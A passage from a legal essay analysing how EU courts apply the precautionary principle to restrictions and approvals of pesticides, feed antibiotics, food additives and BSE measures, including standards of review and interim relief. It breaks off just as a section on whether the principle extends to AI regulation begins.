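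The Commission could have met this requirement with very little work. On the same day, the General Court of the European Union rejected the same complaint in *Bayer CropScience*, the case about neonicotinoids. It explained that the authority must have "acquainted itself with the effects", economic and otherwise, of acting and of not acting, and have taken them into account. The Communication does not prescribe a particular procedure or a formal written report. The authority also need not calculate costs and benefits precisely, and usually cannot, because the calculation would depend on the facts that are uncertain.

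For the neonicotinoids, an internal note to the responsible Commissioner was enough to satisfy the requirement. Officials wrote it on 21 January 2013, four months before the restrictions. Much of the evidence came from the Humboldt study, commissioned by the manufacturers and summarised in an annex, on what a ban would do to the EU's economy, jobs and environmental record. In the annex, officials acknowledged that the Commission had no complete overview of the alternative products, and mentioned that several environmental groups and a study for the European Parliament favoured a total ban.

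One difference between the two cases was therefore a few pages in the file about the measure's consequences. The duty to assess those consequences is still useful, because officials who must write down what farmers will lose are more likely to think of a narrower restriction. But the judges check that officials considered the consequences and hardly check how well they did so.

The standard may have risen since. Bozzini and Stokes (2018), in *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*, point to the Commission's 2017 guidance for its own officials, which calls for a proportionate impact assessment of every decision that invokes the precautionary principle. They read this as a demand for a formal assessment, which the internal note would not have met. The General Court tested the Commission against its Communication, so a company could reasonably ask the court to test it against the newer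 guidance too. People who want more regulation can also use this argument. foodwatch's *Legal Opinion Food and Feed Safety Omnibus* (2026) treats it as a breach of proportionality that the Commission did not prepare an impact assessment for its proposed changes to food and feed law.

An impact assessment has less weight for legislation. The Court of Justice held in *Afton* that the Commission's assessment did not bind the Parliament or the Council, which could choose a stricter measure.

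BASF gained little from its victory. The restrictions had applied for almost five years when the court ruled. The ban on selling and using treated seeds stayed in force because BASF did not sell such seeds and so could not challenge it. As Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions* explains, the company had already decided not to renew fipronil's registration as a seed treatment, so the ruling changed nothing for growers.

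### How long is provisional?

As the ten-year BSE ban showed, a provisional measure can last a long time. What limits it is the authority's duty to review it.

Paragraph 40 of *Staebelow* requires the institutions to amend the rules when new information alters the perception of the risk or shows that a less restrictive measure can contain it. The duty falls particularly on the Commission, because it has the power to propose legislation. A company can therefore win relief without showing that its product is safe, if it shows that a narrower rule would protect people equally well.

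The *Xylella* rules changed for the second reason. Hortipoint reported that in 2020 the European Commission reduced the felling radius from 100 metres to at least 50, and limited felling to infected plants and plants of the same species. In the preamble to the new regulation, the Commission cited scientific developments, its audits and experience with earlier outbreaks as reasons for a more targeted approach. By then, delay had been as much a problem in Puglia as excessive measures. In its *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 5 September 2019* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that Italy had failed to remove infected trees immediately from a 20-kilometre strip at the edge of the infected zone.

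A review can also make a measure stricter. In 2018 the Commission extended its 2013 restrictions on neonicotinoids to all field crops, according to Agence Europe's *General Court stresses principle of precaution to justify restrictions*. Later cases address whether an authority may relax a measure while scientists still disagree.

The rules are less clear about who must do the missing research. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a government that acts on insufficient evidence must itself seek the information it lacks and review its measure within a reasonable time, as Ferri notes in the *Nordic Journal of European Law*. The Commission's Communication lets an authority assign that work to the producer instead. The law at issue in *Afton* assigned it to the Commission, which had to develop a method for testing metallic fuel additives and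 report by the end of 2012.

If the research is never finished, the outcome depends on what the law provides in the meantime. Under the *Afton* directive, the legislature needed a risk assessment to justify either lowering the manganese limit to zero or raising it. Without an assessment, the limit stayed, and the manufacturer bore the cost of the delay. The manufacturer also bore that cost in *Gowan*, because the approval expired unless it was renewed. A ban with an expiry date would instead put pressure on the authority to finish its research.

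Directive 2003/74/EC provisionally banned five growth hormones in cattle farming while the EU sought more complete scientific information, and the ban was still in force more than twenty years later. A provisional measure can reasonably last that long if the question is hard to answer. But an authority that is content with its ban has little reason to pay for research that might end it, and a producer may not pay either if the market is too small to repay the cost. A duty to review has little effect without new evidence, so the authority should also have to show what it has done to obtain that evidence.

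### Risks on the other side

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle cannot guide anyone, because every option carries risks. A ban can deprive people of a product's benefits or drive them to a more dangerous substitute. A rule against every action that might cause harm would therefore forbid the ban as well as the product. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give an answer only because people notice some risks and overlook others, especially less vivid or less familiar ones. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's *Risk vs. Risk* (1995) had already collected examples of regulations that reduced one danger and increased another.

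The logical part of this objection does not apply to the EU version, which does not forbid everything that might be harmful and lets authorities choose to do nothing. The Communication also requires a precautionary measure to reduce risk overall, which an authority cannot judge by looking only at the product. *BASF Agro* shows that the General Court will enforce at least the duty to compare acting with not acting.

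Sunstein's complaint about selective attention is harder to answer, and *Bayer CropScience* is a good test of it. Bayer and Syngenta argued that restricting neonicotinoids might harm the bees the Commission wanted to protect, because farmers who could no longer buy treated seed would spray older insecticides, in higher doses and with less precision. Syngenta added that nobody had assessed those insecticides under the new, stricter methods, so their danger to bees was unknown.

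The General Court of the European Union agreed that the Commission had to expect some farmers to switch to replacement insecticides, but found that the restrictions on neonicotinoids were not "manifestly inappropriate". The Humboldt study dealt mainly with economic losses and did not examine what the replacements would do to bees. Germany, France, Italy and Slovenia had suspended some uses of neonicotinoids for several years without reporting harm to the environment, and the Court allowed the Commission to infer from the lack of reports that any harm was insignificant. Syngenta objected that "if one does not look one will not find". The Court replied that the Commission had met the member states repeatedly and did not need to investigate further.

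The court treated two uncertain risks differently. Doubts about neonicotinoids were enough to restrict them, but doubts about the replacements were not enough to save them, and gaps in the data counted against the manufacturers both times. There is some reason for the difference, since EFSA had examined neonicotinoids and found high risks, while the companies offered little evidence about the substitutes. But the Commission could have asked EFSA to examine the most likely substitutes too, and the judgment did not require it to.

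The judges also relied on an exemption that would limit the use of replacements. It let member states authorise restricted products for up to 120 days if farmers had no other way to control a pest. In *Pesticide Action Network Europe ASBL and Others v État belge* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that states could not use this exemption for seeds treated with products whose use on seeds the EU had expressly banned. That ruling removed part of the 2018 judgment's answer to the companies' argument, though it does not make the judgment wrong about the law as it was then applied.

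The General Court had examined a substitute risk more carefully in *Alpharma*, where Sweden's earlier ban on growth promoters provided evidence about the effects of such a ban. If no country has already restricted a product, an authority could gather similar evidence by restricting it in some regions or for some uses and measuring what people use instead.

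## How closely do the courts check, and can they suspend a measure meanwhile?

When a company challenges a precautionary measure, the EU courts decide whether the authority was entitled to conclude that the product might be dangerous, not whether it is dangerous. Competent experts can disagree about the same inconclusive studies, and a judge is poorly placed to say which of them is right.

### What counts as a manifest error

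In *Aloe Vera of Europe v Commission* (2024), the General Court set out the standard of review. In a complex scientific matter, the judges check whether the authority followed the procedure, got its facts right and avoided a manifest error or a misuse of its powers. To prove a manifest error, the company must produce evidence that makes the authority's assessment implausible. Showing that another assessment would have been equally reasonable is not enough.

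The judges still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything needed to judge the situation, and whether it can support the authority's conclusions. The authority must also show that it considered all the relevant factors.

Suppose an authority bans a dye because mice that ate it developed tumours. The manufacturer will probably lose if it argues only that the experts gave this study too much weight. It has a much better chance if it shows that the experts missed that half the mice had eaten a different dye.

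Judges decide questions of law for themselves, including what a statute means and whether its conditions are met. They also fully review any conclusion that does not depend on complex science. A company challenging a measure may therefore do better to argue about the wording of the legal power than about toxicology.

The legal scholar Vesco Paskalev describes the review in *Pfizer* as a check on whether the institutions' reasoning was valid, meaning that the conclusions followed from the premises, rather than sound, which would also require the premises to be true. In his view, a strict duty to give reasons lets courts control complex scientific decisions without second-guessing the politicians who made them.

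### Too soft or too intrusive?

Van Asselt and Vos (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Uncertainty Paradox*, used *Pfizer* to show a contradiction in precautionary thinking. Authorities and courts rely on the precautionary principle because they accept that science cannot settle an uncertain risk, yet they still turn to scientists for firm answers about it.

In 2002 the General Court let the Council act without proof of a risk, but required an objective scientific basis for the Council's concern. Both sides looked for support in the expert committee's opinion, although the committee had said it could not yet make a full assessment.

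The contradiction can do harm if experts, expecting a court to read their opinion, sound more certain than they are. But a court can ask for rigour without certainty. It can require experts to say what they know, what they do not know and how much the gap matters, and then check that the authority considered all three.

Other critics disagree about whether the courts check too little or too much. Segnana thought that the General Court had applied its own requirements leniently in *Pfizer*, and Dąbrowska-Kłosińska found the judgment on Covid-19 travel bans too deferential. By contrast, France and the Commission accused the General Court of doing the scientists' work in the titanium dioxide case.

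### Titanium dioxide and the clumping particles

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment in paints, medicines, foods and toys. In 2016 a French agency proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. The Committee for Risk Assessment, which advises the European Chemicals Agency, preferred the weaker category of suspected carcinogen. The Commission adopted that category in October 2019 for powders containing at least 1% of very fine particles. The classification concerned a hazard and imposed labelling duties but did not ban the pigment.

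The classification depended heavily on one study in which rats developed lung tumours. If the rats had inhaled so much dust that their lungs could no longer clear it, the overload might have caused the tumours, and the study would be a poor guide to the pigment's danger. The committee used the density of a single particle to calculate that the overload was not excessive. But the particles clump together with gaps between them, so a given weight of dust takes up more room in the lung than the committee assumed.

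Manufacturers and users sued, and in November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification. It found a manifest error in the assessment of the study's reliability. France and the Commission appealed.

The Court of Justice (2025) agreed with them that the General Court had exceeded the limits of its review. Judges could not decide whether the committee had used the right density, because that required a scientific assessment. But the committee had not considered all the relevant factors, since it had not examined how clumping might affect its calculation. The Court therefore upheld the annulment on 1 August 2025. Advocate General Ćapeta had also thought that the General Court went too far, but she thought its judgment should be set aside.

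These two kinds of review are hard to separate. A judge who says that the committee should have considered clumping has accepted that clumping matters, which is a scientific view. But the distinction affects what the committee can do next. It could study the clumping, explain why the rat study remains reliable and recommend the same classification again. If the judges had decided the density themselves, the committee would have had much less freedom to do so.

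The General Court had also objected that the tumours came from the quantity of dust in the lungs rather than from an intrinsic property of titanium dioxide. The Court of Justice did not examine that objection, because the annulment did not depend on it.

### Aloe and the missing threshold

The Commission lost the aloe case on the law. Aloe leaves contain hydroxyanthracene derivatives, a group of laxative substances. In 2017 EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, concluded that the group should be treated as carcinogenic and damaging to genes unless specific data showed otherwise. It could not recommend a safe daily intake. In March 2021 the Commission banned the use in food of all aloe leaf preparations containing these substances, whatever the amount.

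Aloe Vera of Europe sells drinks made from the gel inside the leaf, from which manufacturers can filter all but traces of the substances. The company first argued that the ban breached the precautionary principle. At the hearing it relied instead on the regulation under which the Commission had acted, and the General Court decided the case on that basis.

Under the regulation, the Commission could ban a substance only if it had a known harmful effect and either people were consuming far more of it than in a normal diet or it posed some other potential risk to consumers. Some fruits and vegetables naturally contain hydroxyanthracene derivatives, but nobody had data on how much people normally consumed. The General Court held that the Commission could not treat this gap as proof that no amount was safe. It also found nothing in the file to show that the Commission had relied on some other risk.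 It annulled the ban on aloe preparations on 13 November 2024, along with other parts of the regulation in two parallel cases the same day, according to Agence Europe's *General Court annuls certain restrictions imposed by European Commission on hydroxyanthracene derivatives*.

The ruling is hard on the Commission, because regulators often assume that no dose of a gene-damaging substance is safe. But the legislature had written a separate rule for cases where experts identify only a possibility of harm. In those cases, the Commission places the substance under EU scrutiny, and it remains on sale. An authority that wants the stronger power must meet the conditions for it, even when it relies on the precautionary principle.

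### Has scrutiny tightened?

Other recent rulings also concerned work the Commission had not done. In 2025 the General Court annulled a 96-hour limit on keeping fish at the temperature producers use to stiffen it. According to Food Safety News' *EU fish rule annulled after court verdict* (2025), the Commission had not consulted EFSA. The Commission had called the limit a clarification of existing law, but Chambers' *Food hygiene for fish* explains that the judges found the limit imposed a new obligation, so the Commission had to consult EFSA.

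Courts have applied similar scrutiny to decisions that keep products on sale. PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides, challenged the Commission's refusal to review its renewed approval of the insecticide cypermethrin. The General Court dismissed the case, but the Court of Justice reversed that decision in December 2025. According to PAN Europe's *Key lessons from recent EU Court rulings on Pesticide Regulation* (2026), the General Court had failed to check whether the measures meant to protect insects outside the fields were realistic, or whether anyone had assessed the product's long-term toxicity.

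The Court of Justice told the General Court in August 2025 that it had checked too much, and in December that it had checked too little. The rulings are compatible because in both cases the Court wanted judges to check whether the authority had examined a relevant question, but not to choose the scientific answer themselves.

The legal test has not become stricter. In the aloe case, the General Court took the duty to consider all relevant factors from *Afton*, the 2010 judgment on fuel additives. The Commission had already lost cases over its powers and preparation, including those on appetite suppressants and fipronil. The recent rulings suggest that judges are now more willing to enforce the *Afton* duty, but they are too few to establish a trend, and a list of annulments leaves out the measures that survived. PAN Europe itself lost a case about other pesticide ingredients in October 2025.

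An authority now runs a greater legal risk from an incomplete file than from a debatable scientific judgement. In 2002 the General Court excused the missing expert opinion on bacitracin zinc. After the fish ruling, an authority would be unwise to expect the same leniency where the law requires it to consult its experts.

### Stopping a measure before judgment

The titanium dioxide litigation ended almost six years after the Commission adopted the classification, and the aloe judgment came more than three and a half years after the ban. Bringing a case does not suspend a measure, so a company that needs to keep selling has to ask for interim relief.

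A company that asks the court to suspend a measure must meet three conditions. Its main case must be arguable, which lawyers call a prima facie case. The matter must be urgent, meaning that the company would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The balance of interests must also favour suspension. The judge may consider these conditions in any order and can refuse the application as soon as one is not met.

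The court's president usually decides alone whether to suspend a measure. In the BSE case, *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland v Commission* (1996), the President of the Court of Justice instead referred the UK's application to the full Court, where thirteen judges refused it on 12 July 1996.

The UK said that its exports of cattle and beef products had been worth more than 840 million ecus (the forerunner of the euro) in 1995. It estimated that it could lose over 1.2 billion ecus a year and said that the crisis immediately threatened some 55,000 jobs. The Court accepted that the damage was severe and might be partly irreparable, but was not convinced that the ban had caused it. Demand had fallen a week before the ban, when British scientists and ministers announced the probable link with the human disease, and other countries had already closed their markets. The EU had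 also adopted support measures for the industry.

This reasoning makes urgency hard to prove in any public scare. The announcement that leads an authority to act also frightens customers, so a company may be unable to show which losses the measure caused.

The Court thought the UK's legal arguments were at least arguable, since the ban on exports outside the Community raised complex questions that it could not settle at that stage. But even if the UK had proved irreparable harm, it would have lost on the balance of interests. The judges compared what would happen if either provisional decision turned out to be wrong. Exporters would lose money under an unlawful ban, and some might never recover, but if the judges suspended a lawful ban, people might catch a fatal disease with no cure, which a later judgment could not undo. The Court wrote that "there can be no hesitation" about which risk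 weighed more.

The UK gained more from the Commission than from the Court. While the application was pending, the Commission relaxed the ban for semen, gelatin and tallow, and the UK withdrew those parts of its request at the hearing on 19 June.

### Pfizer, Alpharma and the size of the loss

The antibiotics companies applied in less alarming circumstances, since nobody could point to a patient whom virginiamycin or bacitracin zinc had harmed. The president of the General Court also recognised that the parties fundamentally disagreed about when an authority could withdraw an antibiotic as a precaution, and that the question needed thorough examination.

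He still refused to suspend the ban, as the Court of First Instance (1999) announced on 30 June 1999. The companies had to show that the ban could threaten their existence or permanently damage their market shares. They could still sell the antibiotics outside the Community, and they had not proved that Pfizer's factory in Rixensart or Alpharma's plant in Oslo would close. He added that the ban was not final, because the institutions would re-examine it by the end of 2000. In practice, that prospect did little to help the companies, since the ban was still in force when they lost their main cases in 2002.

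Weighing the interests, the president found it "not impossible" that resistant bacteria could pass from animals to people, and held that public health must take precedence over economic considerations. "Not impossible" is a much lower level of evidence than in the BSE case, where the scientists had called exposure to BSE the most likely explanation for the new disease. If an authority only has to show that serious harm is not impossible, courts will suspend almost no precautionary measures. That low threshold is easier to defend for a few weeks than for the years that a main case can take.

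Large companies also find it harder to show that a loss is serious. In December 2007 the president refused applications from the makers of four pesticides. According to the Court of First Instance (2007), he compared each company's alleged loss with the worldwide turnover of the group to which it belonged. The losses came to less than 1% of turnover, so he found that they were not serious. He therefore did not need to consider whether the companies had an arguable case or how dangerous the pesticides were.

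This approach makes sense if interim relief exists to prevent ruin, because a large group can survive until judgment. But it means a multinational may have to obey a plainly unlawful measure for years, while a small company with the same loss could obtain a suspension.

### Companies that obtained a suspension

Some companies have won suspensions. In October 2000 the president of the General Court suspended the withdrawal of several appetite suppressants, seven months after the Commission had ordered it. The Commission appealed, including in *Commission of the European Communities v Cambridge Healthcare Supplies Ltd* (2001), but the suspensions remained in force at least until the President of the Court of Justice ruled on the appeals in April 2001. Because the known risks of these drugs had changed little since 1996, it was harder to argue that patients needed immediate protection.

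After the General Court annulled the withdrawals in November 2002, the Commission itself sought interim relief, asking the Court of Justice to suspend the annulment during its appeal. In *Commission of the European Communities v Artegodan GmbH and Others* (2003), the Court's President refused because the Commission had not shown urgency. An authority that loses at first instance therefore cannot assume that its measure will stay in force while it appeals.

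DuPont obtained a suspension for flusilazole, a fungicide that the Commission had approved for only eighteen months and for certain crops. The Commission argued that no harm was imminent because it might extend the approval. *(Re)evolution of the Test of Urgency for Interim Relief before the EU* (2011) recounts that the president rejected this argument. He suspended the restrictions on 19 July 2007, according to AgriBusiness Global's *EU: DuPont Wins Flusilazole Case*. The General Court gave its final judgment almost six years later, in *Du Pont de Nemours (France) SAS and Others v European Commission* (2013). Without the suspension, the approval would have expired long before then.

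The third example is napropamide, whose approval the Commission refused in November 2008. United Phosphorus was already seeking approval again through a special resubmission procedure. *(Re)evolution of the Test of Urgency for Interim Relief before the EU* says that the president declined to apply the urgency conditions "rigidly and mechanically" and took account of how far the new application had progressed. Forcing a product off the market shortly before the authority let it back on would have made little sense. The Commission approved napropamide in November 2010.

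Health can also favour the applicant. In September 2007 a judge suspended EU rules that relaxed controls against BSE-related diseases, at France's request.

| Case | Starting date | Interim result | Time to interim order | Time to main judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSE export ban | 27 March 1996 | Refused | 3½ months | 2 years 1 month |
| Antibiotics in feed | 17 December 1998 | Refused | 6½ months | 3 years 9 months |
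| Appetite suppressants | 9 March 2000 | Granted | 7 to 8 months | 2 years 8 months; 3 years 4 months with the appeal |
| Flusilazole | 12 February 2007, when DuPont sued | Granted | 5 months | 6 years 2 months |
| Napropamide | 7 November 2008 | Granted | 5½ months | Approved by the Commission after 2 years |

The UK accounted for some of this time, because it waited eight weeks before applying for relief from the BSE ban. The Court decided seven weeks later. In very urgent cases, the president can suspend a measure before hearing the other side, until there is time for a full order. National courts can also suspend measures taken by national authorities, as a court in Rome did with the order to fell healthy olive trees.

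For a product with a short commercial life, the interim order may matter more than the final judgment. A feed additive manufacturer can return to the same market after three years if its customers have not switched to another product, but a company whose product would be obsolete by then gains little from an annulment. To have the measure suspended, that company still has to prove that its loss would be serious for its whole corporate group and that money could not compensate for it.

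## Can the principle oblige an authority to act?

In most of the cases so far, an authority had restricted something and used the precautionary principle to defend the restriction. The principle can also support the opposite complaint, that an authority allowed too much or did nothing. *Artegodan*, the 2002 judgment on appetite suppressants, seems to provide a basis for that complaint. In it, the Court of First Instance described precaution as a general principle "requiring the competent authorities to take appropriate measures" against specific potential risks to health, safety and the environment, and to put those interests before economic ones.

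"Requiring" is stronger than the "may" of the BSE judgments and the General Food Law. But no one in *Artegodan* asked the court to make the Commission act. The Commission had withdrawn the drugs and lost, so the case did not test whether it could have been liable for leaving them on sale. The same judgment makes the use of the principle depend, as a general rule, on the level of protection the authority has chosen. An authority must therefore meet a level of protection that it largely sets itself, so the duty is a real constraint only when someone else, usually the legislature, has already fixed the level.

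### Paraquat and the worker in Guatemala

Paraquat is a weedkiller that farmers had used for some 60 years in more than 120 countries. Thirteen countries had banned it, including Sweden, Denmark, Austria and Finland. In December 2003 the Commission nevertheless added it, subject to conditions, to the list of substances allowed in pesticides sold in the EU. Sweden, supported by the other three, sued to have the listing annulled, and the Court of First Instance (2007) ruled in its favour on 11 July 2007.

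Researchers had published studies on a possible link between paraquat and Parkinson's disease. The manufacturer that applied for approval never mentioned them, and the Commission's reports did not assess them. The Commission nevertheless wrote that there were no indications of damage to the nervous system. It also relied on a French study of how much paraquat farm workers absorb, without putting that study through the required assessment.

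The legislation prohibited any exposure above a fixed limit, called the acceptable operator exposure level. In a study in Guatemala, one worker who used paraquat under the proposed conditions was exposed to 118% of that limit. The Court of First Instance held that this result alone showed that the approval failed to protect human health. The French study had advised against knapsack spraying, which gave the judges a further reason to doubt that paraquat was safe.

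The assessment of the danger to wildlife was also incomplete. The Commission said it had considered 14 uses of paraquat, but it had examined the danger to hares only in stubble fields and to bird embryos only in alfalfa fields. It gave no reason for leaving out the other 12 uses, and it could not show that its proposed safeguards for hares would work.

The judges applied the *Artegodan* standard of evidence to the approval itself, so reasonable doubts based on solid evidence meant the Commission should not have granted it. They added that an authority may rely on restrictions on use only after establishing beyond reasonable doubt that those restrictions make the product meet the legal requirements.

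IEEP's *Court of First Instance Quashes Commission Directive on Paraquat* (2007), a briefing from an environmental policy institute, called the judgment a severe setback for the Commission and the agrochemical industry. It is less clear how much of the result was due to precaution. An approval that let workers exceed a statutory limit would probably have been unlawful anyway. If every worker had stayed below the limit, Sweden could still have complained about the unread Parkinson's studies, but the Commission could have assessed them and approved paraquat again. According to Agence Europe's *Court of First Instance annuls Commission's authorisation of use of paraquat* (2007), the Commission's two options after the judgment were a new assessment and an appeal.

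EU pesticide law also helped Sweden. Pesticides may contain only approved substances, so annulling the approval had the effect of a ban, and the judges did not have to order anyone to adopt one.

### France and the infected flocks

France tried to stop the Commission from relaxing a precaution already in force. Since 2003, the authorities had been required to kill and destroy the rest of a flock, apart from genetically resistant sheep, whenever inspectors confirmed scrapie in a sheep or goat. In June 2007 the Commission relaxed this rule for flocks in which a laboratory test had ruled out BSE. Member states could now let farmers keep the animals under surveillance for two years or send them to slaughter for human food. Only animals over about 18 months old would have a rapid test first.

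The Commission assumed that scrapie could not infect people and that laboratory tests could reliably tell it from BSE. EFSA had supported both assumptions with reservations. It knew of no evidence linking scrapie to human disease, but could not rule out that animal diseases of this family other than BSE might pass to people. It thought the tests appeared reliable but could not be assumed to be perfect. When the Commission summarised EFSA's opinion, it left out the reservation about the tests' accuracy and changed "appear" to "are".

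In *French Republic v Commission of the European Communities* (2007), the Court of First Instance judge hearing France's application for interim relief criticised this editing. He also considered figures from the French food safety agency, which estimated that tests at slaughter missed about half of the infected sheep in infected flocks. The agency calculated, as a rough guide to scale, that under the new rules at least 1,000 French carcasses with significant amounts of infection would have entered the food supply in 2006.

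The Commission replied that laboratories had tested 2,377 sheep and 339 goats with scrapie-like disease since January 2005 without finding BSE. It also cited an EFSA estimate of 0.3 to 0.5 BSE cases per 10,000 sheep slaughtered. France answered that the Community had some 67 million sheep. At that rate, about 2,000 to 3,400 of them would be infected.

On 28 September 2007 the judge suspended the relaxed rules. He wrote that when someone invokes a serious risk to health, a judge weighing the interests will "almost inevitably" favour protecting health. The companies that wanted to keep selling antibiotics for animal feed had lost under that approach. It helped France because the Commission was now the one reducing protection. If France eventually lost, the suspension would only have delayed the new rules. Without it, a later win for France could not undo the harm to people who had already eaten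 infected meat.

The Commission asked EFSA to clarify its opinion and then readopted essentially the same rules in June 2008. France obtained a second suspension that October. But it lost the main case in September 2011, when the General Court found no breach of the precautionary principle, as Agence Europe's *Commission regulation on combating TSE is valid* (2011) reported. The Court of Justice dismissed France's appeal on 11 July 2013, according to Agence Europe's *Encephalopathy decision goes against France* (2013).

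France lost the main case even though scientists still could not rule out that scrapie might infect people. It had needed only serious arguments to obtain interim relief, but to win the main case it had to produce evidence that made the Commission's assessment implausible. The General Court repeatedly described the remaining risk as low, very low or extremely low.

The Commission had also explained its position better by then. In its *Commission Decision of 24 September 2009* (2009), on a related dispute about milk, it pointed out that EFSA's doubts came from experiments on mice and primates. These did not reflect human genetics, and the way researchers had infected the animals might not resemble natural exposure.

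In the BSE case, the Court of Justice had upheld a ban on exporting cattle semen because nobody had definitively excluded transmission. In the scrapie case, a similar doubt did not oblige the Commission to keep destroying flocks. When the risk is uncertain in this way, an authority may choose whether to act, and the courts will usually accept either decision if the authority has examined the evidence and can explain its choice. Suing still helped France, because the interim orders kept the relaxed rules out of force for most of the four years before the General Court's judgment.

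### Challenging the legislation

A broader challenge targets the legislation under which authorities approve products, as in *Blaise* (2019), the case about the damaged glyphosate containers. The French court asked who should supply the safety tests. It also doubted whether authorities had to consider how a pesticide's ingredients act together, and whether they could approve a finished product without testing its long-term toxicity.

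The Court of Justice accepted that the legislature must respect the precautionary principle, checked whether the legislature had made a manifest error, and found none. It read the regulation as requiring authorities to consider the combined effects of the ingredients, and as prohibiting any product with immediate or delayed harmful effects on health. The activists failed to show that the regulation was invalid, but later challengers could use this demanding interpretation against individual approvals.

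Paulini objects that the Court examined the regulation "in a vacuum", without considering how authorities applied it. A special committee of the European Parliament had found in 2018 that national pesticide authorities were short of staff and money and relied too heavily on the EU's assessments of active substances. The objection fairly describes pesticide control, but the Court had been asked whether the legislation was valid, and poor enforcement does not make a law invalid. Advocate General Sharpston had said that concerns about glyphosate would count only if they revealed a "systemic and fundamental failure" in the regulation.

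Precaution has affected how the Court interprets legislation more than whether the Court upholds it. In *Confédération paysanne* (2018), the Court had to decide whether an exemption from the EU's rules on genetically modified organisms covered new methods of inducing mutations. According to the preamble, the exemption was for techniques with a long safety record. The Court held that extending it to newer methods would fail to respect the precautionary principle, so organisms produced by those methods needed a risk assessment. Advocate General Bobek had argued the opposite, partly because nobody had identified a concrete risk. His argument was somewhat circular, since a risk assessment is how such a risk would be identified.

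### The PAN Europe cases

PAN Europe has used this method against national authorisations. One result was the January 2023 ruling that limited the 120-day emergency exemption, which Belgium had used for seeds treated with neonicotinoids. The Court relied on the exemption's wording and on the regulation's aim of putting health and the environment before crop production. The ruling left states free to grant emergency authorisations in other cases.

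The April 2024 judgment in case C-308/22 concerned Closer, an insecticide containing sulfoxaflor. EU countries share the work of assessing pesticides, so one country examines a product for a whole zone and the others normally follow its assessment. The Dutch authority had relied on another country's assessment to authorise Closer, and PAN Europe argued that this ignored newer knowledge about the danger to bees.

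The Court held that a state may depart from the shared assessment, particularly if it has more reliable data showing an unacceptable risk. Opponents can challenge the assessment in that state's courts and use current science to show that the official guidance is out of date. In two related cases decided the same day, the Court required authorities to consider relevant and reliable current knowledge about whether a pesticide might disrupt hormones.

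These rulings make it harder for an authority to approve a product by following old guidance and ignoring new research, but they do not determine what the authority must conclude after reading that research. In each case, PAN Europe had an authorisation to challenge, which someone seeking a new ban may not have.

### Asking for a ban that does not exist

Suppose researchers publish worrying studies about a product that needs no approval, and the Commission does nothing. Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides an action for failure to act. The applicant must first call on the institution to act. If the institution does not define its position within two months, the applicant has another two months to go to court.

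The institution can usually end such a case by replying, even with a refusal. The applicant may then be able to seek annulment of the refusal, but only if it could have challenged the measure it asked for. The action also succeeds only if the institution had a duty to act. If the legislation says only that the Commission may restrict a product, the Commission's inaction is normally lawful.

Sweden successfully sued the Commission for failing to carry out a clear legal duty. EU legislation required the Commission to adopt scientific criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals in biocides, such as disinfectants and insect sprays, by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline and said it first needed an impact assessment. In December 2015, in case T-521/14, the General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act, because the duty was clear and did not depend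 on an impact assessment. The judgment obliged the Commission to adopt criteria but did not determine how strict they should be.

Member states can bring annulment actions without showing that a measure affects them in particular. Private applicants generally have to show that it concerns them directly and individually, meaning that it affects them because of characteristics that set them apart from everyone else. Pfizer met this test as the only producer of virginiamycin. The test is harder for potential victims to meet when more people share the risk, and a patient who might one day catch a resistant infection would fail it because everyone else faces the same danger.

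Since 2009 the test has been easier for some non-legislative acts, but applicants must still show that the act directly changes their legal position. In 2016 the General Court refused to hear a challenge by PAN Europe and two beekeepers' associations to the EU approval of sulfoxaflor because they had not shown this. PAN Europe later reached the Court of Justice through the Dutch courts because it could contest a national authorisation of the pesticide Closer. That route is not available when an EU institution simply fails to act, because a national court cannot ask the Court of Justice to declare such a failure.

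Environmental associations can also ask an EU institution to review its own act or omission under the Aarhus Regulation, which implements a treaty on access to environmental justice. They can then challenge the reply in court. PAN Europe used this procedure against the approval of cypermethrin. Since 2023, groups of at least 4,000 people from five or more member states have also been able to request a review. But an omission qualifies only if it may breach environmental law, so applicants must still identify a legal duty to act.

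A government that cannot persuade the Commission may try to act alone. In November 2008 EFSA and the French agency concluded that scrapie could pass from ewes to lambs through milk. France banned milk from infected French flocks and in December asked the Commission for EU emergency measures. Under the General Food Law, the Commission must act immediately if it is evident that food is likely to pose a serious risk that member states cannot contain. The Commission restricted the use of the milk in animal feed, but most member states saw no need for further restrictions on food. In March 2009 the Commission refused France's request.

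France had already banned imports of such milk in February, using a clause that allows interim national measures when the European Commission has not acted. The Commission considered the ban more than necessary "even taking into account the precautionary principle", and ordered France in September to suspend it. France did not comply, and in July 2013 the Court of Justice found it in breach of EU law, as Agence Europe's *Scrapie* (2013) reported.

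### How strong is the duty?

An authority must examine serious evidence before it approves a product. If the legislation sets a limit or a condition for approval, the authority must also refuse a product when there is reasonable doubt that it complies. But the EU courts have not ordered a new ban in any of these cases on the basis of the precautionary principle alone, and France could not use the principle to keep an existing ban.

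This restraint makes sense because some uncertainty remains about almost every product, and a general duty to act on it would let opponents challenge any measure short of a ban. Judges would then have to decide how much risk society should accept, a decision that the court in *Pfizer* left to political authorities.

But the result favours inaction. A company that loses its market usually has standing to sue and a specific measure to challenge. When an authority does not act, the people it might have protected are often unknown and may have no decision to challenge. Governments and associations can partly make up for this, but they need something definite in the legislation to rely on, as Sweden had with an exposure limit in the paraquat case and a deadline in the case about hormone-disrupting chemicals.

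## Does the principle extend to artificial intelligence?

As of December 2026, neither the Court of Justice nor the General Court appears to have applied the precautionary principle to artificial intelligence (AI). The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, entered into force only in August 2024, and cases like those on antibiotics took years to reach judgment. For now, lawyers have to argue by analogy from cases about beef, feed additives and olive trees.

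If the principle applies, the Commission could defend an order against an AI model by showing scientific grounds for concern, and judges would use the principle to interpret unclear provisions. Otherwise the Commission would have to rely on the wording of the legislation alone.

### The argument from the case law

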